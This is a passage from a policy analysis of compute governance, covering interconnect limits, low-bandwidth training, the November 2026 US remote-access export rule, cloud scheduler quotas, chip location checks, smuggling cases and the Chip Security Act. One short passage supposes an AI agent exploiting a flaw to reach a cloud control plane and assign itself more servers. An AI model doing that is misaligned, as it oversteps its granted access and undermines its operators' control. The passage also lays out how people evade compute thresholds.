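| Changing the rule later | Impossible if set in fuses | New pods, or signed changes to the list | A new decision for each cluster |
| Existing chips | Possible if the maker can limit links in firmware | Needs new firmware and supervised assembly | Needs encryption on each link and a guarantee processor |
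| Performance cost | Slows every job that uses the links | Little within the pod, severe outside it | About 3% for NVLink without dedicated circuits |
| Who has to cooperate | The chipmaker | The chipmaker and the assembler | Makers of the chips, cards and some switches, plus the approval service |

### Training with infrequent communication

All three controls become less useful if developers can train large models without constant communication. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such method, DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then sends only the overall change in its weights. The method averages these changes, and every group continues from the result. In their tests, DiLoCo communicated 500 times less than ordinary training and produced models of similar quality, although the models had at most 400 million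 weights.

*Streaming DiLoCo with Overlapping Communication* (2025) made the exchanges smaller. Groups send part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and round the numbers to about four bits. This cut the bandwidth needed to train models with billions of weights to roughly a hundredth. In a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, Charles and colleagues found that, when well tuned, it held up better than ordinary training as models grew.

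In the trillion-weight example, rounding to four bits shrinks each exchange from 2 terabytes to 0.5. If the racks synchronise every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds to send it, which requires an average of 4 gigabits per second. Synchronising after every step without rounding would require 1,600 gigabits per second. A large company could easily rent a 4-gigabit connection between cities.

Groups of volunteers and small companies have trained models this way over the internet. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-weight model on up to 112 H100s across three continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-weight model that participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that run used about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Nobody has publicly shown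 that the method works at the threshold.

Large companies have their own reasons to close that gap. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers are keen to train across several smaller sites. A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research has continued the work in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which training across distant sites loses very little efficiency, and conclude that rules on AI development would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

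The next question for a fixed set is how slow the outside channel must be. The table shows how long three transfers would take for a whole pod.

| Speed limit for the pod | Load a trillion-weight model (2 TB) | Exchange its compressed update (0.5 TB) | Exchange a 10-billion-weight model's update (5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 33 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 100 MB/s | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 50 seconds |
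| 10 MB/s | 56 hours | 14 hours | 8 minutes |

At 1 gigabyte per second, pods could synchronise the trillion-weight model about every 50 steps, so the limit would barely hinder them. At 10 megabytes per second, they could do so only every 5,000 steps, a tenth as often as in the original DiLoCo tests. The lower limit would hardly affect a chatbot. If each of the rack's 72 GPUs wrote 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the rack would send less than 0.3 megabytes per second. But loading a new model would take more than two days, and a service that produces video might not work at all. The limit would also do little to stop pods from jointly training a 10-billion-weight model.

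A speed limit also can't stop pods from sharing text, because text files are so small. Developers increasingly train models on answers that other copies of the model generate. Separate pods could generate these answers and send them to one pod for training, well within a limit of 10 megabytes per second.

Speed matters less when a regulator controls the keys, because an unapproved chip can't decrypt an update however long it has to receive it. Some data still leaves the cluster unencrypted, since a developer has to be able to save its own model and answer its customers. Petrie and Aarne suggested delaying outside data by a few seconds, which would achieve very little against groups that synchronise every 1,000 seconds. The delay would have to last hours or days, which would also hold up a developer's ordinary data.

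Even when copies of a model communicate infrequently, each copy needs fast internal links, because a trillion-weight copy has to be spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. A severe cap on scale-up links, or a pod too small to hold a whole copy, would therefore hinder training more than a cap on the links between pods. Researchers are also working to reduce the traffic within each copy. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) draws on DiLoCo and on methods for compressing the data that passes between parts of one model.

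### An exemption for chips that can't be clustered

In March 2026, the US government came close to proposing an exemption like RAND's. According to a draft seen by Reuters, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed an export licence. CNA's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that such an installation would have been exempt if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.

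The rest of the draft rule dealt with order sizes and political conditions. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments, and that installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits from American officials. Larger orders could have depended on investment in American data centres. Saif Khan, a former national security official, thought the rule could help reduce smuggling, but he considered its licence requirements too broad because they applied worldwide.

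The condition on clustering addressed a gap, because eleven buyers with 950 chips each would have 10,450 between them, enough for the 289-day run. But software would have been weak protection on servers that the buyer administers. If it blocked only fast links, the eleven sites could still synchronise occasionally over the internet.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after Reuters reported its contents. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes an official who said the text "was always a draft". A former official said the withdrawal was due to disagreements within the administration.

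The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats connections differently. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries. The rule also removed an earlier licence exception for low processing performance, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

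The threshold is a total performance score of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H800 chips, in one data centre or several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition includes no minimum network speed, so it might cover sites that synchronise a model every 17 minutes. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS could count them together, and to consider keeping the computing they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

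## Controls in cluster schedulers and cloud management systems

A cloud provider can limit computing by refusing to allocate more machines to a customer, without modifying the chip. The provider's control plane makes that decision before any of the customer's code reaches an accelerator. It also records the customer's name, which is needed to apply the American rule on remote access. Chips, network cards and switches cannot supply that name.

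### How a job gets its machines

At a large cloud company, the process usually goes like this:

1. A customer opens an account, which links a name and a means of payment to everything the customer does later.
2. Someone logs in and requests machines, say 64 servers with eight GPUs each.
3. The control plane checks that the account has permission and that the request fits its quota, the most it may use at one time.
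4. A placement program picks free servers, loads the customer's software and joins the servers in a private network.
5. The control plane logs when the customer received the machines and when it gave them back. The bill comes from these logs.

Many customers then run their own scheduler to share the rented machines among their staff. Two common choices are Slurm, an open-source program from supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014 to manage packaged programs across many servers. Slurm can cap an account's total GPU-minutes and refuse to start a job that couldn't finish within what is left. Public supercomputing centres use such limits to keep research projects within their allocations, so the mechanism is well tried. Kubernetes' standard quotas cap how many GPUs a group can request at once but keep no running total, so a limit on chip-hours would need extra software.

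Slurm can also be set to gradually reduce its record of past use, so that heavy users eventually get their turn again. If recorded use halved every week, the total for the 289-day run would never exceed about ten days' worth of computing.

A customer that administers its own Slurm can also delete the limit. An enforceable limit therefore has to be in the provider's control plane, isolated from anything the customer can change. Providers run the control plane on separate servers, and customers can reach it only through an interface that accepts certain requests. Amazon's Nitro cards move part of this work off the server's CPU. A customer with full rights over 64 rented servers can rewrite all the software on them but can't allocate itself another server.

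### Adding up chip-hours

A provider could apply a training threshold in five steps:

1. Verify who the customer is and which company ultimately owns it.
2. Group all the accounts that belong to the same owner.
3. Multiply the chips each account used by the hours it held them, adjust for the type of chip, and add up the results.
4. Before granting a request, check whether it would take the group past the limit.
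5. If it would, refuse the request or hold it for approval. If a running job reaches the limit, warn the customer, allow time to save the work, and take the machines back.

The 289-day run on 10,000 chips takes about 69.4 million chip-hours. If the developer splits it among 20 accounts with 500 chips each, how much of the run the provider finds depends on which accounts it connects.

| How the provider groups the accounts | Largest total it finds | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
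|---|---|---|
| Each account separately | 3.5 million chip-hours | 5% |
| By payment details, which five accounts share | 17.3 million | 25% |
| By declared parent company, which 16 accounts name truthfully | 55.5 million | 80% |
| By actual owner | 69.4 million | 100% |

The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in the second step. The provider has one clue that doesn't depend on paperwork. Clouds normally keep customers' private networks apart, so the holders of 20 accounts would have to ask the provider to connect their networks before the accounts could exchange gradients at full speed. Accounts that synchronised only every few hundred training steps, as in DiLoCo, could send their updates over ordinary internet connections without such a request.

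Chip-hours, like a count of operations, also don't show what the computing is for, so a provider would do better to treat the limit as a reason to ask questions than as an automatic cut-off. Stopping a real training run would destroy little of the work. A developer that saved its model every hour would lose at most 10,000 chip-hours, about 0.01 percent of the total, and could then take the saved model to another provider, whose count would start at zero.

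Checking requests in the scheduler or cloud management system is still the cheapest control at any layer. The check happens once per request, so it takes no computing power from the accelerators, and it works as well on a chip from 2020 as on a new one. A provider could change the threshold in an afternoon. The main expense is the staff who verify customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

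Until recently, American export rules dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three quarters of that rented capacity was in Southeast Asia.

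The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the official text of the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Under its central provision, section 744.24, anyone who exports or re-exports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre where certain companies have, or will have, the use of chips with an "aggregate TPP" above 12 million. TPP is total processing performance, the score used in the older export rules, and "aggregate" means the sum over all the chips. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

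BIS doesn't give the threshold as a number of chips, but the law-firm article in the National Law Review does. An H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so 758 of them total 12,000,656, just over the threshold.

| Hardware | Score per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 GPU | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 GPU | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 GPU | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
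| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the speed assumed for the 289-day run, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million that a customer could have received each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn.

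Read literally, the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use, regardless of how long they use them. Renting 800 H200s for one afternoon would exceed it, but renting 700 for a year would not, even though the second customer would get more than a thousand times as much computing. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity, so either may change. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

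A second test depends on a customer's share of the data centre's computing. BIS now reads a 2023 control as covering chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing. Holland & Knight quote BIS as maintaining that the 2023 control was never limited to companies that received the chips themselves. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a small site's 1,000 H200s meets only this second test, because it has 60 percent of the computing but stays below the first test's 12 million. One that rents 800 of 100,000 meets only the first test, because it exceeds 12 million but has less than 1 percent of the computing.

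The requirement can also begin after delivery, if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Its owner or operator then needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Sites that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

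The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption would be hard to enforce through a scheduler. A customer could also use the same GPUs to train a language model, and the scheduler records the name of a submitted program but usually not what the program does.

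The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the bill passed the House but hasn't become law. In the new rule, BIS claims at least part of that authority without the bill.

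### Why the evidence has to come from the operator

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 5,000 H200s and rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. A location check would correctly place every chip in Malaysia. Power meters might show that someone was training a model. A tap on the outside network would probably record encrypted traffic, and the customer could log in through an office in another country. The exporter knows who bought the servers, but only the operator has the contract, identity documents, payments and logs that connect the Shanghai company to those 1,000 chips.

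Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions the rule raises, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. The question about intermediaries matters because, as Holland & Knight explain, the rule extends to a permitted customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A scheduler's records identify the intermediary but not the company it is working for.

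BIS seeks this information through the companies that sell the chips. An exporter has to obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, its procedures for establishing who its customers really are. These checks have to cover indirect ownership and control as well as the customer's own address. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep the records. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

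This puts pressure on operators that need more chips, since a supplier risks a violation by selling to one that won't answer. If an operator answers falsely, the exporter can ask for documents, but it has no access to the control plane and may never learn that a customer in Singapore is a shell company.

BIS took a similar approach to companies in China, the country whose access the United States wants to restrict. Its January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review of some chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access.

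Some lies are harder to sustain because other records could contradict them. If the Malaysian operator attributed the 1,000 chips to a shell company, it would need matching invoices and payments. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the chips would earn about $17.5 million a year, and an auditor could try to trace that money through the bank. Delivery records could expose chips that the operator left off its inventory. BIS will already have some of those records, because suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil must report monthly how many chips they shipped.

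Auditors can also make it harder to change the logs without being caught. The operator could send a regulator a hash of each day's allocation log, and a log edited later would not match its hash. This wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company on NVIDIA's no-sale list, shows how much these controls depend on the operator. Global News reports that it sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting chips to China. NVIDIA has found no proof of smuggling. But if the suspicion were correct, the government would be relying on a company that had already broken the export rules to provide evidence about its own customers.

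### The environment built for G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the best-known operator to build its management systems around American export conditions. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised it to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. G42 runs such chips under a compliance framework it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which is meant to control who can use the hardware and to produce evidence for regulators.

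A requirement of this kind can go much further than the remote-access rule, because the government can refuse the next shipment to one identifiable company if the records look wrong. But auditors would have to check every allocation. Each GB300 scores 54,000, so the 35,000 authorised chips total about 1.9 billion, nearly 160 times the remote-access threshold of 12 million. G42 would pass that threshold by giving restricted companies just 223 chips, or 0.6 percent, which an auditor who sampled a few dozen allocations could easily miss.

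The public descriptions of the environment come mainly from G42 and its partners, and there doesn't seem to be a published independent test, so it is harder to judge what the environment proves. Outsiders would want to know whether G42's administrators can assign a server without leaving a record, and whether anybody outside the company receives the logs directly. If G42 alone holds the logs, outsiders still have to rely on the operator, however well organised the environment is.

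American policy seems to be moving towards approving operators by name. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Such approval is quick to use once granted, but it is based on what the government knew about the operator at the time.

### Clouds without a provider

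The cases so far assume that the customer and the operator are different parties and that the operator has some reason to enforce the limit. Even then, enforcement can fail if a customer's program escapes its isolated environment. For example, an AI agent working for a customer might find a flaw that lets it reach the control plane and assign itself more servers. A provider that rents machines to highly capable agents has good reason to run the control plane on separate hardware and keep its credentials off customers' servers.

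Separation doesn't help when nobody outside the site runs the control plane. Google, for example, sells a version of its cloud that a government or company can run on its own premises with no connection to Google. The buyer gets the same kind of accounts, quotas and logs, but its own staff administer them, and Google can't count the chip-hours or stop a job. Google could make the management software expire without a renewed licence, much as in offline licensing. That would protect the software but wouldn't enforce the limit, because the owner could install Slurm on the same servers and keep running jobs. Under the remote-access rule, the owner of such a site is still legally responsible for whom it serves, but the vendor can't keep monitoring it.

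Large AI developers that own their data centres pose the same problem at a larger scale. A know-your-customer check is pointless when the customer is the company itself, and the scheduler's accounts are labels for internal teams, which the developer can assign as it likes. The developer could also remove 1,250 eight-GPU servers from the scheduler's inventory and start jobs on them by hand, which would take 10,000 GPUs out of the scheduler's records without breaking into anything.

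An outside body could require its own approval for every allocation above, say, 5,000 GPUs. This would help against a rogue team, or managers who want to ignore company policy, because the scheduler would refuse their jobs. If a company was caught cheating, there would also be a clear written record that it had made a false declaration. But a company whose leaders decided to cheat could bypass the scheduler, and someone outside would have to notice the missing machines. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would use about 25 megawatts. That much electricity would be hard to explain unless the company also ran a much larger site whose power bill it had already declared.

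## Controls that travel with a chip and controls tied to a site

Accelerators change owners and countries, so a control that worked in the first data centre may not work in the next. This section sorts the controls described so far by whether they still bind after somebody resells, moves or steals the chip. Those that do are said to travel with the chip, while those the new owner can leave behind are tied to the site.

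Legal duties are more likely than technical controls to still apply after a chip moves. American export law applies to foreign resellers as well as American exporters, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* quotes the principle that "the law follows the goods". But a regulator has to find the chips before it can charge anyone.

### Which controls survive a resale

| Control | After the chip changes owner or country | Result |
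|---|---|---|
| Slower chip or limit set in fuses | The limit works anywhere | Travels |
| Off-switches on the die, licence in firmware | The chip stops when its stored licences run out | Travels |
| Fixed set of partners | The chip has fast links only to its old partners | Travels |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | The enclosure still reacts to an intrusion | Travels |
| Tamper-evident seal | The seal moves with the chip, but the inspector doesn't | Mixed |
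| Guarantee processor on a network card | It binds only if the accelerator won't run without that card | Mixed |
| Fleet Intelligence | The chip keeps its signing key, but the new owner needn't install the agent | Mixed |
| Limits in drivers, signed training records | The new owner installs other software | Tied to the site |
| Scheduler quotas, customer checks | The new owner runs its own scheduler | Tied to the site |
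| Power meters, cameras, network taps | The equipment stays in the building | Tied to the site |

Controls that depend on both the chip and the site mostly fail because the chip can be moved without the part that collects its proof. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the clearest example. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen can still sign a statement, but only if someone there runs software that requests one.

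Licences can also be forwarded to smuggled chips. In Petrie's design for offline licensing, the owner can request a licence by email, so a front company in Malaysia could request licences for chips in China and send them on. The lock would work as designed, but the chips would keep running until the regulator stopped trusting the front company. A licence therefore works better against a thief, who has no approved owner to request one, than against a smuggler who still controls an approved owner.

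*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a strong enough guarantee processor would make location checks unnecessary, since a regulator could enforce the rules remotely wherever the chip was. No such processor is on the market yet, so location checks are still needed.

### Timing a reply

A satellite-navigation receiver would be the obvious way to find a chip, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message:

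1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key registered for that chip.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.
5. Other landmarks repeat the measurement, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

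Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so for a round trip of *t* seconds

greatest distance = 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2 km.

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km. Radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km.

Suppose an exporter has approval to send chips to a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them in 10 ms. The chip's key can't be in China, because even light in a vacuum would need about 13 ms to travel to Hainan, the large island in the far south of China, and back, a distance of nearly 2,000 km each way. The reply doesn't show that the chip is in Johor, because Jakarta is also within 1,000 km of Singapore.

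The check has to be much tighter near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a chip being in China. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km), which corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 ms. Cables rarely run straight, and the measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing took 5 ms, the possible distance would grow by 500 km. An accuracy of 80 km therefore needs a landmark close to the data centre and a chip that signs very quickly.

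An operator can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is nearby, while a slow one might be due to distance, a busy network or an indirect cable route. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more precise method that compares the delays with past measurements and picks the most likely location. This method assumes that the chip's connection is typical, so the estimate could be wrong if the operator has unusually fast private lines.

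The check needs a powered, connected chip, so it gives no information while chips are on a ship, in a warehouse or in a data centre cut off from outside networks. It locates the key rather than the chip, so if somebody extracted the key and used it on a server in Johor, the landmark would keep getting fast replies while the chip worked in China. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify its measurements.

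### What smugglers have done

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), which introduces a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on location checks, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 45 of the 10,000-chip training runs used as an example here. The CAIS Action Fund estimates 140,000 for 2024 alone.

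Chips are usually smuggled into China through resale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told the publication Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found several routes through which export-restricted Nvidia chips are sold, and Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives the figures. Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of larger contracts with small local suppliers. Another $13.4 million worth of chips passed through countries such as Vietnam,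 India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. The largest category involved shell companies and hidden ownership. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so the totals could be much higher.

A 2026 American indictment is a useful test of site controls because it describes an inspection that smugglers had allegedly prepared for. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that, according to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and inspectors were shown non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

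| Case | Location check | Operating licence | Inspection or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica servers | The replicas couldn't have signed a reply | Stops the real servers once the regulator refuses renewal | The replicas could pass a visual check, but not a power-on test |
| Purchases by Chinese universities | No reply, or one from far outside the approved country | Stops the chips, unless a middleman obtains licences | Inspectors would need access in China |
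| Resale through a third country | The chips never reply from the declared site | Stops the chips once the regulator drops the shell company | Shipping papers, which smugglers can forge |
| Chips rented to a Chinese company from abroad | No alarm, because the location is correct | No effect if the operator's licence is valid | Customer records, if they are honest |

A location check would have raised suspicion in the first three cases only if someone had compared the replies with a register of exported chips and their approved sites. A server that had supposedly run in Southeast Asia for six months without sending a signed reply would stand out, even if its sticker looked genuine.

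Physical inspection is another way to catch replicas. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Removing a few chips shouldn't disturb a data centre much, and a reserve stock could cover the gap. Meeting the deadline is weak evidence of where a chip was, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. The proposal therefore also depends on courier records and on staff who can recognise a swapped serial number.

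Megaspeed, the NVIDIA customer that resisted inspections, is harder to classify because nobody has established publicly what happened to its chips. According to KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, Huang learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, and NVIDIA put it on the no-sale list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

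If those chips had gone to China, an expiring licence would have let the regulator shut them down by not renewing it, which the no-sale list couldn't do. A location check would have given NVIDIA some evidence without a visit, but only if Megaspeed had allowed the chips to respond. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, only customer records could have shown a problem, which is why the November 2026 rule on remote access relies on them.

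At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang publicly acknowledged smuggling for the first time, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He also told the senators he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted the chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*.

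His account of leaks further down the supply chain fits the resale cases, in which smugglers divert chips before they reach an approved data centre. A control tied to a site has no effect on a chip that never arrives, although the site's records may show that it is missing.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal leaves open which kind of control to use. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a draft by one of the bill's sponsors, defines this as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism and gives four examples:

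- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from a company with American headquarters that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips;
- location checks in which the chip replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

Audits and certificates are tied to a site. Location checks only partly travel with the chip, because its owner has to connect it to a network. The Secretary could therefore comply with the Act without changing anything on a chip. That approach would suit American cloud companies, which already control their foreign data centres, but it would be weak against a reseller that disappears after taking delivery.

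The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is just as broad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the bill at length, Rehman (2026) points out that it requires only one mechanism and lets Commerce choose which. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Another weakness is that the bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which location checks need.

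### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Better evidence comes from a rudimentary location check that has worked on H100s and from the location features NVIDIA has built into Fleet Intelligence, but neither shows how well the check would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might cheat.

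Cost is a weaker objection. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis critical of the bill, puts the cost of a firmware update at under $1 million and that of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The larger network would cost about as much each year as 400 chips at the roughly $30,000 each paid in the university purchases. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These figures leave out companies' spending on compliance staff, audits and investigations, which CSIS expects to be an ongoing burden.

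CSIS also argues that a chip's failure to respond proves little, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection. Supporters reply that isolated sites could use audits or certificates instead. For ordinary sites, the size of the problem depends on how many chips stop responding for innocent reasons. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, 4,500 of a million exported chips would permanently stop responding each year, or about 12 a day. At the 5 percent failure rate assumed earlier for sealed enclosures, the total would be 50,000 a year, or 137 a day. Investigators couldn't visit every site, but owners could return the broken chips or document their disposal.

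Knowing a chip's location also gives little information about how it is used, as in the earlier example of a Shanghai company renting chips in Malaysia. This is a reason to add customer checks while keeping location checks, since most known smuggling cases involve chips in the wrong country.

The dispute over kill switches is partly about what the bill requires. The CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording, which also appears in the August 2025 draft, does not clearly stop Commerce from choosing such a mechanism, so a foreign buyer could reasonably want a firmer promise.

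Location checks don't need a kill switch. The chip keeps computing wherever it is, and the CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) still warns about adding to the attack surface, the places where an intruder could try to break in.

Buyers' trust is harder to settle with technical arguments. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied this, but CSIS expects such suspicions to help foreign chipmakers that present themselves as neutral. The CAIS Action Fund argues instead that governments could allow more exports to friendly countries if they could check where the chips went. Both effects are plausible. A control that travels with the chip is more likely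 to worry honest buyers than one tied to a site, because it lasts as long as they own the chip, whereas an inspection agreement can end.

### The defence bill

Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, The Korea Times reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). The Trump administration had given feedback on some of the measures but had not endorsed them.

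A draft House amendment from June, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), takes a slower approach. It would have Commerce assess possible mechanisms and their costs, then recommend a set. That is closer to the trade associations' July 2025 request for a full review of feasibility and standards before any mandate.

On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text, which Rehman expected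 in December.

The committee version gives Commerce one year after enactment to require the first mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and may require them within two years after that. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first deadline would be December 2027 and the last would be December 2030. Estimates of the engineering time for location checks range from six months to four years. Transformer attributes the six-month estimate to IAPS, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years.

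The requirement appears to apply when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already abroad that stay with their current owners. If smuggling continued at the pace implied by the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips, about 225,000 more would enter China before the first deadline.

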